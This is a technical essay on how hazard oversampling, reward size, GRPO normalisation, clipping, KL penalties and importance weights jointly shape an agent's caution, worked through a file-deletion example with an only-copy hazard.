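Some learning algorithms oversample rare hazards without the designer choosing to. An agent that uses experience replay stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random draws. For each step, it compares its prediction of future reward with a target, which is the reward it received plus its prediction from the next state onwards. The difference is the temporal-difference error, δ. The agent minimises a loss computed from δ, and the gradient of that loss determines how far and in which direction the prediction moves. Prioritised experience replay draws steps with large errors more often, so it oversamples rare disasters, which produce very large errors.

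Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved that changing the sampling has the same average effect as changing the loss. Let pr(i) be the priority of step i, and λ the average priority in a buffer of N steps. Their Theorem 1 states that uniform sampling with loss A gives the same average gradient as prioritised sampling with loss B if, for every step,

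gradient of A = [pr(i)/λ] × gradient of B.

The proof follows from the two sampling probabilities. Uniform sampling draws step i with probability 1/N, and prioritised sampling draws it with probability pr(i)/(Nλ). Dividing the second by the first gives the factor pr(i)/λ.

The paper's main example compares squared error, ½δ², with absolute error, |δ|. The gradient of squared error is δ itself, so large errors cause large adjustments. The gradient of absolute error is always +1 or −1. Suppose the buffer holds two steps with errors of 4 and −1. Uniform sampling with squared error gives an average gradient of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. With absolute error and each step's priority set to the size of its error, four draws in five give +1 and one in five gives −1, an average of 0.6. Multiplying this by the average priority of 2.5 also gives 1.5.

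The average gradients match, but in this example the variance is 6.25 with uniform sampling and 4 with prioritised sampling, once the factor of 2.5 is included. By Theorem 2, among all combinations of loss and priority with a given average gradient, the variance is lowest when the loss is absolute error and the priorities equal the size of the original gradient. This combination makes every adjustment the same size.

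Theorem 1 is about losses, and weighting a loss differs from scaling a reward. Scaling a reward changes the number the agent is trying to predict, while weighting a loss changes only how much errors in that prediction count. The weight therefore shifts the prediction when a single prediction has to cover conflicting outcomes.

Deleting an ambiguous folder is such a case. With L = 99, a single prediction has to cover a thousand outcomes of 1 and one outcome of −99. Under uniform sampling, squared error leads to the mean, about 0.90, and absolute error leads to the median, which is 1 with or without the hazard. If the agent uses squared error with priorities proportional to |δ| and no importance weights, it in effect minimises the cube of the absolute error, and the prediction settles at about −2.07. That would be the ordinary mean if the hazard were about 32 times as common. So prioritised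 replay can oversample hazards enough to change "delete" to "hold back", even if the designer never changed the scenario mix.

Standard prioritised replay includes importance weights and usually raises them to full strength during training. Fujimoto and colleagues show that while the correction is partial, squared error becomes an error raised to a power above two, which favours outliers. They blame this for the method's poor results on continuous control tasks, where an agent moves a simulated body.

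They then tested how much the sampling itself contributes. They built two algorithms with the same average gradient. LAP samples by priority, while PAL samples uniformly and uses a changed loss. Both limit the bias towards outliers. They added each to TD3, an established algorithm for continuous control, and averaged the scores over ten runs on five standard tasks in the MuJoCo simulator.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with standard prioritised replay | TD3 with LAP | TD3 with PAL |
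|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| Humanoid | 6,438 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |

Fujimoto and colleagues found no meaningful difference between LAP and PAL, so on these tasks changing the loss could replace prioritised sampling. The 95 per cent confidence intervals on Humanoid are wide, about ±706 for LAP and ±519 for PAL, so the large gap between their scores there may not reflect a real difference.

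The results were different on ten Atari games. Compared with standard prioritised replay, LAP improved the final score by 53 per cent on average, with a median of 25 per cent. PAL improved it by 4.5 per cent on average, but its median change was a 9 per cent loss, and it did worse on six of the ten games. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that sampling matters more here because some of the games have long horizons or sparse rewards. Learning about rare hazards is probably more like learning those games than like teaching a robot to run, since few of the agent's steps carry any information about the hazards. If so, a matching average gradient is weak evidence that the two methods will produce equally good agents.

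### When the mix changes the best policy

Enrichment changes the best policy only if the agent's observations leave the hazard uncertain, or if the model lacks the capacity to separate the cases. Otherwise, it doesn't make the ideal agent more cautious.

An agent that can distinguish the scenarios, and act on the distinction, can choose the best action for each one, so multiplying all the rewards in the hazard scenario by 50 doesn't change which action is best there. The multiplier matters only when one choice has to serve several scenarios, because it then affects how much each scenario counts.

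Jiang and colleagues derive the ambiguity half of this condition from Bayes' rule. After any history of observations and actions, a policy's value is an average over the possible scenarios, weighted by their probabilities given that history. If the history leaves only one possible scenario, the original frequencies no longer affect the value. They note that uncertainty can also persist because removing it isn't worth what it takes.

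Suppose, for example, that an agent can look for a backup before deleting files, and that checking always reveals whether they are an only copy but carries a penalty of 0.2. With L = 99, checking is worthwhile if there is more than about one hazard per 494 ordinary requests. At the deployment odds of 1 to 1000, the agent should delete without checking, but at the training odds of 1 to 20, it should check. Enrichment therefore affects the decision to check, which the agent makes while still uncertain, but not what it should do once it has the result.

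Limited capacity has a similar effect. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2025) illustrates this with an attacker crossing a grid. If the attacker can choose a separate action for every cell, the distribution of starting positions doesn't affect the best policy, provided every cell has some chance of being the start. If the attacker must behave the same way throughout a block of cells, the best policy is a compromise that depends on how much time the attacker spends in each cell, and therefore on where the attacker is likely to start.

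Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for predictive models in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, much as Dmochowski and colleagues did for moving a threshold. With enough data, a model doesn't need importance weights if its family includes the true relationship. Otherwise, the best approximation depends on where the examples are concentrated, and Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that this can remain true even for very flexible models. More capacity doesn't resolve ambiguity, because it can't reveal a backup that the agent has no way to see.

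The mix can also matter when designers replace the penalty with a limit, such as a maximum average rate of lost files. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states in which the agent always knows where it is, yet the best policy depends on how often it starts in each. A limit on an average links the states, because a policy that stays well below the limit in one can exceed it in the other. A designer who enforces safety this way can't assume enrichment is harmless just because the agent can recognise every hazard.

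## Where do sampling and reward size stop being interchangeable?

Sampling rate and reward size are interchangeable only if the learning algorithm uses rewards at the size the designer set. Many algorithms rescale rewards, cap them, or balance them against something else, but don't change the training mix. A penalty of 99 may then have no more effect than a penalty of 1, while enriching hazards by a factor of 50 still has its full effect. In other set-ups, the sampling rate stops mattering instead.

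### Scoring attempts against each other

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the comparison replaces a second network that would predict rewards, which takes a lot of computation to train for language models.

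Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a request to delete files that have no other copy. It deletes them once, for a reward of −L, and leaves them alone seven times, for a reward of 0. The average reward is −L/8, and the standard deviation is L√7/8, or about 0.33L. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the deletion a score of −2.65 and each of the other attempts a score of +0.38. L cancels, so a penalty of a million gives the same scores as a penalty of 1.

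Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a general version for rewards of 0 and 1. If m of G attempts succeed, the update moves the model from the failures towards the successes by √(m(G − m))/G times the contrast between them. The same holds for rewards of −L and 0, because the scores depend only on the split between successes and failures. With groups of two, the scores show only which attempt did better, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

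This changes what the agent learns about ambiguous requests. In an ordinary request, one deletion among seven refusals scores +2.65, the exact opposite of its score in a hazard. If the requests look alike, the agent deletes equally often in both, so an average hazard group pushes against deletion as hard as an average ordinary group pushes for it, and the more common scenario determines what the agent learns. With 20 ordinary requests for every hazard, it learns to delete, even if L = 99. With the same mix and penalty but without the division, it learned to hold back. Under GRPO, it would learn to hold back only if hazards outnumbered ordinary requests, which requires k above 1,000. The effective penalty in this case is k alone, so enrichment doesn't add to a penalty already imposed by L.

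### Three levels of outcome

L no longer cancels completely when a group contains three different rewards. Suppose the task is to free some disk space, and the agent can succeed (1), refuse (0) or delete something valuable (−L). Out of eight attempts, four succeed, three refuse and one deletes something valuable. With L = 1, a success gets a normalized score of 0.90 and a refusal gets −0.54, so training discourages refusing. With L = 99, a success gets 0.39 and a refusal gets 0.36, so training encourages both almost equally.

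When the penalty L is large, the gap between success and refusal in a group with a catastrophe is about 3/L, compared with 2 in a group with four successes, four refusals and no catastrophe. The agent therefore learns very little about finishing the job from groups where an attempt ended in catastrophe.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every score is zero. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) notes that the algorithm can therefore fail to distinguish a group in which every attempt fails from one in which none does. For example, the agent learns no more from eight attempts that delete the only copy of some data than from eight that safely refuse. The method's remedies include varying the randomness of the attempts so that they differ more often, and adding a shaping step that makes losses count for more than gains.

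Bay and Yearick call a group of attempts silent if they all succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is silent is p^G + (1 − p)^G. From recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be silent.

When misbehaviour is rare, a group is more likely to be silent, meaning that all its attempts earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Suppose the agent recognises hazards and deletes in only 1 per cent of hazard attempts, but in half of ordinary ones. About 92 per cent of hazard groups of eight are then silent, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary groups. DAPO, a training method, discards silent groups and samples more prompts to replace them. In this example, an enrichment factor of 50 falls to about 4 among the groups that remain, so the model doesn't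 learn from the mix the designer chose.

Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate, a group of eight attempts gives on average only 54 per cent of the update that a very large group would give. A group needs 69 attempts to reach 95 per cent. By symmetry, the same figures apply to an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time.

### Dropping or moving the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues propose Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With L = 99, the group with one deletion and seven refusals now gets scores of −86.6 and +12.4, while the mirror-image group of ordinary requests gets +0.875 and −0.125. The hazard group's scores are 99 times as large in magnitude, so the penalty again has its full effect and enrichment multiplies it as before.

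They removed the division for a different reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the same complaint about groups that split seven to one. The division enlarges such a group's scores about threefold when the rewards are 0 and 1, but shrinks them about 33-fold when the rewards are 0 and −99.

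Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length. Because of that division, GRPO penalizes a failed attempt of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) half as much per token as one of 1,000, even if both end in the same disaster.

Another option is to keep the division but apply it earlier. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each kind of reward separately, multiplies the results by weights and adds them up. For the disk-space task, the designer would need one reward for completing the task and another for avoiding harm. Giving the harm reward a weight of 99 changes the scores, but writing −99 instead of −1 in the reward itself does not, because normalising cancels the difference. The table compares the scores for the group with four successes, three refusals and one catastrophe.

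| Method | Success | Refusal | Catastrophe | Gap between success and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, L = 1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| GRPO, L = 99 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |
| Dr. GRPO, L = 1 | 0.63 | −0.38 | −1.38 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO, L = 99 | 12.9 | 11.9 | −87.1 | 1 |
| GDPO, harm weight 1 | 1.38 | −0.62 | −3.65 | 2 |
| GDPO, harm weight 99 | 38.4 | 36.4 | −262.9 | 2 |

GDPO then rescales the scores across the whole batch. This can shrink every gap, but unlike GRPO's division, it preserves the proportions between groups.

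Simply removing the division also has risks. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Without the division, average accuracy was 29 per cent, close to GRPO's 30 per cent, but the model never produced the correct format. GRPO achieved the correct format 76 per cent of the time and GDPO 81 per cent. The researchers attribute the failure to unstable training. The correctness reward also ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, and the division might have evened out this difference. Restoring a penalty of 99 creates a much larger imbalance.

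Reward weights don't always have the intended effect either. When Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a maths model for correct answers and for staying under a length limit, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often its answers exceeded the limit. They explain that training optimizes the easier goal first, almost regardless of the weights. Changing the weights had more predictable effects once the model earned the length reward only for correct answers.

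Designers who set a limit on harm instead of a penalty face a related problem. The algorithm then adjusts a multiplier on the harm, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that under GRPO's shared division, raising one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the task reward and every other limit. In a group whose attempts differ only in whether they cause the harm, the multiplier cancels just as L does, so the algorithm can keep raising it without affecting that group. Their solution is also to normalise each component first. They report that this kept agents closer to the limits without reducing task performance in a grid world with lava, a driving benchmark and a maths task.

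Developers differ on whether to use the division. DeepSeek-V3.2 drops it, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues. Two teams could therefore write the same penalty into the same task and train models with quite different levels of caution.

### Clipping rewards and errors

Some training code clips rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range, so that no single result can cause a very large update. If the range is −10 to 10, a penalty of 99 becomes 10, and the agent holds back when the probability of a hazard reaches 9 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Raising the penalty L above 10 has no effect. Enrichment still multiplies the effect of the clipped penalty, so a designer could recover an effective penalty of 99 by making hazards 9.9 times as common.

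This repair can fail if there are more than two actions. In the earlier example with three actions, asking was best, and in the hazard it lost 10 while deleting lost 99. After clipping at −10, deleting and asking are equally bad in the hazard, and deleting is better everywhere else, so no enrichment factor can make asking the best action. Dividing all the rewards by the same constant would also keep them small, but it would preserve their relative sizes.

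Other algorithms clip the error in a prediction instead. Fujimoto and colleagues note that DQN, a widely used algorithm that predicts future reward, traditionally uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, usually switching at an error of 1. With that threshold, the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction has a magnitude of at most 1 for any single outcome, however extreme.

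In the earlier example of one prediction covering a thousand safe deletions and one disaster, these pulls balance at 0.999, and they would still balance there if the bad outcome were −1,000,000. With 20 ordinary outcomes per hazard, the prediction falls to 0.95. It reaches 0, the value of holding back, only when hazards are as common as ordinary requests. The same majority rule applies under GRPO, but for a different reason.

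(GRPO also contains a step called clipping, but that step limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. It doesn't cap the reward.)

### Staying close to a reference model

Developers often want reinforcement learning to improve a model without changing it too much. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one they started with, so that training maximises

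average reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference model's. It is the average of ln(policy probability / reference probability) over the actions the policy takes. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best policy has a simple formula for any situation that the agent can recognise. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy takes action a, r(a) for the reference probability and R(a) for the reward. The task is to maximise

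Σ π(a) × [R(a) − β ln(π(a)/r(a))],

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one action to another must make no difference, so the derivative must have the same value, C, for every action:

R(a) − β ln(π(a)/r(a)) − β = C.

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = r(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Enrichment cancels out of this formula because sampling a situation 50 times as often multiplies both its rewards and its KL penalty by 50, which leaves the maximum where it was. Scaling only the rewards changes the exponent. For example, take L = 2 and β = 0.5, with a reference model that deletes half the time. If the agent recognises an only copy, the best policy deletes it with odds of exp(−4), or about 1.8 per cent of the time. Enrichment by any factor leaves this at 1.8 per cent, but doubling L to 4 reduces it to about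 0.03 per cent.

In an ambiguous situation, R(a) is an average over the hazard and the ordinary case, so enrichment changes it. Enrichment can move the average no further than the hazard's payoff, −L, and reaches that only if the training mix is all hazards. Increasing the penalty can move the average without limit. The next table uses the same numbers and starts from the deployment odds of 1 to 1000.

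| Multiplier | Deletes if hazards are that many times as common | Deletes if the penalty is that many times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 50 | 85% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 3.1% | practically never |

Deletions in this example can't fall below 1.8 per cent, however much the designer enriches the sample. The two columns already differ slightly at 50 because enrichment dilutes the ordinary requests, which shrinks the average reward a little. The overall scale of the reward now matters because the KL penalty doesn't shrink with it.

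The size of β determines whether any of this is noticeable. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) gives 0.04 as the default in Hugging Face's training library TRL. With plain rewards, β = 0.04 and L = 2, the odds of deleting a recognised only copy would be exp(−50), so raising the deletion penalty further would be pointless. Liu, Chen and colleagues add that developers of reasoning models can drop the KL penalty when an automatic checker supplies the reward. They consider it more useful when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, which is accurate only for text like its training data.

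GRPO with a KL penalty does not follow the exponential formula. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* shows that, for large groups, GRPO uses the reward only after dividing it by its standard deviation. For a recognisable hazard with two outcomes, this division cancels L and the KL penalty cancels the effect of enrichment, so neither changes the policy that training settles on. The designer would have to change β or the reference model instead.

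### Networks that fit all their data

Large neural networks can often fit every example in a fixed training set, including the mislabelled ones. When they do, importance weights may lose their effect. The evidence comes mainly from classifiers, where giving hazards more weight is equivalent to increasing the penalty for misclassifying them.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each. They varied the weights from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship. Differently weighted networks agreed on 82 per cent of test images, compared with 78 per cent for networks that had the same weights but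 different random starting points. (The first figure compares majority votes among nine networks, which probably raises it a little.)

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain why in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. An example's margin, m, measures how far the network's output is on the correct side of the boundary. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the loss on a correctly classified example is roughly exp(−m) once m is large. Giving that example a weight of 50 has the same effect as subtracting 3.9 from its margin, because the natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9 and so 50 × exp(−m) is about exp(−(m − 3.9)). This matters when margins are around 2, but once every example is on the correct side, the network can keep lowering the loss by enlarging all its margins, and a fixed shift of 3.9 becomes negligible.

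Xu and colleagues prove that when a linear model can separate the data, its boundary converges to the one with the largest minimum margin, whatever the weights. The convergence is slow, since their bound on the remaining difference shrinks with the logarithm of the number of steps. The weights continue to matter when no boundary can separate the data.

That exception may not protect ambiguous situations as it should. Two folders that are equally ambiguous to a person still have different names and dates, and a large network can memorise which one was precious. Byrd and Lipton tested something similar by giving 5 per cent of their images the wrong label. The weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

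Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. They replaced the exponential tail with one that falls off like 1/m, where m is the margin. A weight of 50 then gives 50/m, which is the same as dividing the margin by 50. Under the exponential tail, the same weight shifts the margin by a fixed 3.9 units, which becomes negligible as margins grow. On image tasks, the new loss with weights beat cross-entropy with weights by up to 9 per cent in accuracy. However, the right weight may no longer equal the imbalance ratio. In their theoretical example, correcting an imbalance of 10 to 1 takes a weight of about 1,000, the cube of 10.

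There are also simpler remedies. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, restored some of the weighting's effect, but they object that the strength of the weighting then depends on an unrelated setting. Stopping training early also helps. When they adapted BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to lose their effect, and developers normally stop after three or four.

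The effect of oversampling hazards depends on whether the designer copies examples or adds distinct ones. The effect of copies fades as the effect of weights does, as Wang and colleagues point out, because copying an example amounts to weighting it. Distinct hazards have a lasting effect because each adds a new point that the boundary has to accommodate. When Byrd and Lipton removed images from one class and weighted the loss to compensate, the networks still favoured the class with more images. A designer who stages many different hazards and relies on importance weights to restore deployment frequencies could likewise find that the correction fades while the effect of the added hazards remains.

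Newer work on language models shows a smaller difference between the two methods. In *Upsample or Upweight?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained translation models on up to 56 million sentence pairs for a common language and 600,000 for a rare one. They proved that sampling the rare language more often and weighting it more heavily are equivalent if each update uses all the data. With small random batches, weighting produces noisier gradients. In their test, the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with sampling. The models learned faster with sampling but were more likely to overfit the rare language, although both methods eventually reached the same validation loss.

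Their formula for the noise suggests that the file-deletion example would behave similarly. If every example's gradient is about the same size, using weights to reproduce 50-fold enrichment makes the average squared gradient about 3.2 times as large as it is with sampling.

*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that loss weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, so they may become less reliable with scale. The weights are most likely to lose their effect when developers train for a long time on the same small set of staged hazards. A short fine-tuning run can end before that happens, and an agent that keeps encountering newly simulated hazards has no fixed set to memorise.

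### Which settings shape the policy

The table describes the policy that training settles on, not how quickly it gets there. Requests are ambiguous unless the table says otherwise.

| Training set-up | Does the size of the penalty matter? | Does the sampling rate matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards without normalisation, including Dr. GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO, two outcomes per group | No | Yes |
| GRPO, three outcomes per group | Weakly; a huge penalty blurs success and refusal | Yes |
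| GDPO | Only as a weight on the harm reward | Yes |
| Clipped rewards | Only up to the clipping limit | Yes |
| KL penalty, recognisable hazard | Yes | No |
| KL penalty, ambiguous request | Yes | Yes, up to a limit |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, recognisable hazard, two outcomes | No | No |
| Large network that fits a fixed dataset completely, with cross-entropy | Weights on hazards fade | Copied hazards fade; new ones count |

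## When does uncorrected enrichment count the same harm twice?

Designers count the same harm twice when they set the penalty to match the full harm of a disaster and also train, without correction, on a mix in which disasters are more common than in reality. The agent then gives up far more useful work to avoid the harm than the designers' own figures justify.

### How the threshold moves

In the file-deletion example, deleting is better than holding back when the odds of a hazard are below 1/L, which is the earlier probability threshold of 1/(1 + L) expressed as odds. Uncorrected enrichment multiplies the odds by k, so the trained agent deletes only when the true odds are below 1/(kL).

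Suppose that L = 100 and k = 50. The agent should start to hold back at a risk of about 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 100), but after uncorrected training it starts at about 0.02 per cent (odds of 1 to 5,000). A request with a true risk of 0.1 per cent falls between these two thresholds. Deleting is worth +0.90 in deployment, but in the enriched mix the risk is about 4.8 per cent, so deleting is worth 0.952 − 4.77 = −3.8 and the agent holds back.

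The two thresholds lead to different decisions only for requests with a true risk between 0.02 and 1 per cent. Both agents delete below that range and hold back above it. The damage therefore depends on how many requests fall inside the range. In this example the average request does, since the deployment odds are 1 to 1000.

### Two designs that count the harm once

One correct design keeps L = 100 and applies importance weights, which bring k back to 1. Another leaves the mix uncorrected and sets L = 2, so that kL is again 100. Deleting at a true risk of 0.1 per cent is then worth 0.952 − 0.095 = +0.86 in the enriched mix, so the agent deletes.

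The design with L = 2 is harder to maintain. Anyone who reads the reward will think that a lost archive matters only twice as much as a tidy folder. If a colleague stages twice as many hazards, the effective penalty doubles to 200 without any change to the reward. If another colleague adds importance weights, the effective penalty drops to 2, and the agent will delete files that have a 30 per cent chance of being someone's only copy. When the agent has more than two actions, a small L with a large k also inflates the cost of asking, as in the earlier three-action example.

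### What double counting requires

Enrichment counts the same harm twice only when all four of these conditions hold: the reward already reflects the full severity of the harm, the algorithm responds to the size of the reward, the situations are ambiguous, and nothing corrects for the oversampling.

| Design | Agent holds back from a true risk of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L = 100, k = 50, all four conditions hold | 0.02% | Harm counted twice |
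| The reward carries only part of the severity (L = 2) | 1% | Correct |
| The algorithm ignores the size of the penalty | 2% | Harm counted once, through the mix alone |
| The agent can recognise only copies | No threshold needed | Correct for any k |
| Importance weights undo the mix | 1% | Correct |

The condition about severity depends on what the designers want, so an engineer can't check it from the code alone. Training with L = 100 and k = 50 is a mistake if the designers think a lost archive is as bad as 100 needless refusals, but correct if they think it is as bad as 5,000 and are counting on the mix to supply the remaining factor of 50.

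An algorithm whose updates do not depend on the size of the penalty, such as GRPO with two outcomes per group, slightly undercounts the harm, because a threshold of 2 per cent accepts too much risk when the loss is 100. Clipping can leave the harm partly double counted. With a limit of −10, the effective penalty is 500, which is still more than the loss of 100.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows why ambiguity matters. Their agent crosses a series of rooms and then eats an apple or a banana without seeing which is correct. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct 70 per cent of the time, so always choosing it earns 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 3. The rewards already account for the banana's higher stakes. But if training raises the apple's share above 10/13, or about 77 per cent, the apple becomes the better choice. If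 the correct fruit were labelled, the shares wouldn't affect the best choice. The uncorrected curriculum, which picked whatever levels the agent found hardest, made the shares swing back and forth, and its agent did worst of the three compared.

Importance weights can also undo the mix partially. Raising them to the power of one half leaves an enrichment factor of about 7, and therefore an effective penalty of about 707 and a threshold of 0.14 per cent. This threshold gives the right decision for the request with a 0.1 per cent risk but not for one with a 0.5 per cent risk.

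Some methods boost rare cases twice instead of correcting for the first boost. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated robots on fixed logs in which expert behaviour may be scarce. They sort the log into clusters, draw steps from the small clusters more often, and also give those steps more weight in the loss. If each measure fully offset the imbalance, a log with nine poor steps for every expert one would be treated as if it had nine expert steps for every poor one. Their agents beat a standard method on most of the mixed logs, although another change to the algorithm may explain some of the gain. They boosted expert behaviour, but the same arithmetic applies to hazards. A designer who enriches hazards 50-fold, to 1 in 21, and then weights the loss so that both classes count equally has raised k to 1,000.

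### A limit on harm, measured on the enriched mix

Designers who can't choose a penalty for a lost archive may instead set a limit, such as one lost archive per 2,000 requests. The harm can still be counted twice, even though the reward contains no penalty. The limit already reflects how much harm the designers will accept, and the rate of lost archives is normally measured on the training mix.

Suppose the agent destroys a fraction f of the only copies it encounters. Its rate of harm is f multiplied by the share of hazards, which is 1/21 in training and 1/1001 in deployment. An agent that just meets the limit in training will therefore cause less harm than the limit in deployment, by a factor of (1/21) ÷ (1/1001), or about 48. The designers asked for one loss per 2,000 requests and got an agent that allows one per 95,000. (The factor is the ratio of the hazard shares, 47.7, and not the ratio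 of the odds, 50.)

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, fine-tuned a language model under a limit of this kind. One model scored its answers for helpfulness and another for harm, with harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. They limited the average harm score over the training prompts because it is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning that every answer will be harmless. In the first of three rounds, the prompts came mainly from publicly available safety datasets. In later rounds, they added prompts that researchers had found to provoke bad answers, and lowered the limit from 0 to −3. Since harmless answers score below zero, each ordinary prompt leaves some room under the limit for harmful answers to other prompts. The limit is therefore stricter when the mix has few ordinary prompts, though not by exactly the ratio of hazard shares.

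Despite the strictness, human judges rated the final model much more helpful than the original. Harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. However, the test prompts leaned heavily towards safety topics, so these results are weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests.

Later work defines the limit the same way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) expresses it as an average over the prompt distribution, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates it from prompts drawn uniformly from the training set. The limit applies to the prompts developers sample, which may not resemble the ones users send.

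The effect should be largest for agents that violate the constraint as often as they are allowed to. In a grid world where 20 per cent of the tiles were lava, Girgis and colleagues set a limit of 1 per cent on violations. Under their method, the agent's violation rate rose towards the limit instead of staying near zero. If that agent moved to grids with 2 per cent lava, its rate would presumably fall well below 1 per cent, and it might still make detours that the limit no longer required. This problem doesn't arise in their own tests, which use environments whose distribution stays fixed.

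A limit of zero is an exception, because zero divided by 48 is still zero. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes hard constraints, which apply at every step, from limits on average harm. It also warns that a fixed constraint can become unsafe or overly conservative when conditions change, as they do on the first day of deployment if enrichment is uncorrected.

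### A learned penalty coefficient

Algorithms often enforce a limit with the adjustable multiplier described earlier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint.

A learned price might seem to cancel enrichment. If hazards are 50 times as common, the algorithm could settle on a price 50 times lower. But this happens only if the designers loosen the limit to match the new mix. Otherwise the price goes up. Suppose the agent can sort requests into three groups:

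| Requests | True risk | Ordinary requests | Hazards in deployment | Hazards with k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look safe | 0.005% | 60,000 | 3 | 150 |
| Unclear | 0.1% | 39,000 | 39 | 1,950 |
| Suspicious | 5.5% | 1,000 | 58 | 2,900 |

At deployment frequencies, a limit of one loss per 2,000 requests allows 50 losses. The agent can delete everything in the first two groups, losing 42 archives, and still delete a few suspicious folders. The penalty per lost archive settles at about 17, the value at which deleting suspicious folders breaks even (1,000 ÷ 58).

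In the enriched mix, the same limit allows 52 losses, but deleting every folder that looks safe would cause 150. The agent therefore deletes only about a third of those folders and none of the others, and the penalty per loss rises to 400 (60,000 ÷ 150). Each hazard also counts 50 times, so the effective penalty is 20,000 instead of 17. Useful deletions fall from about 99,000 to 21,000.

The designers can prevent this by applying importance weights when they measure the harm rate, or by multiplying the limit by 47.7. Either way, the Lagrange multiplier settles at about 0.34, so the effective penalty is again 50 × 0.34 = 17. Capping the Lagrange multiplier, as *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* does, only limits the damage. With a cap of 100, the effective penalty in this example would be 5,000 and the agent would still exceed the limit in training.

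Learning the weight on the harm score during training has advantages over fixing it in advance. Dai and colleagues compared a learned weight with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. Training with weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness, training with weights of 0.5 or less reduced safety, and even the moderate weights did worse than the learned one. But the learned weight suits the training prompts, and a different mix of prompts would produce a different weight.

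### A hazard detector trained on balanced data

Enrichment can also enter through a component that another team built. Suppose a classifier from another team estimates the chance that a folder is an only copy, and the reward for deleting is 1 minus 100 times this estimate. The agent may train at deployment frequencies, but if the other team trained the classifier on equal numbers of hazards and ordinary requests, the classifier has a k of 1,000. A folder with a true risk of 0.1 per cent then gets a score of about 50 per cent, so deleting it appears to be worth −49 instead of +0.9. The agent will delete only when the true risk is below about 1 in 100,000.

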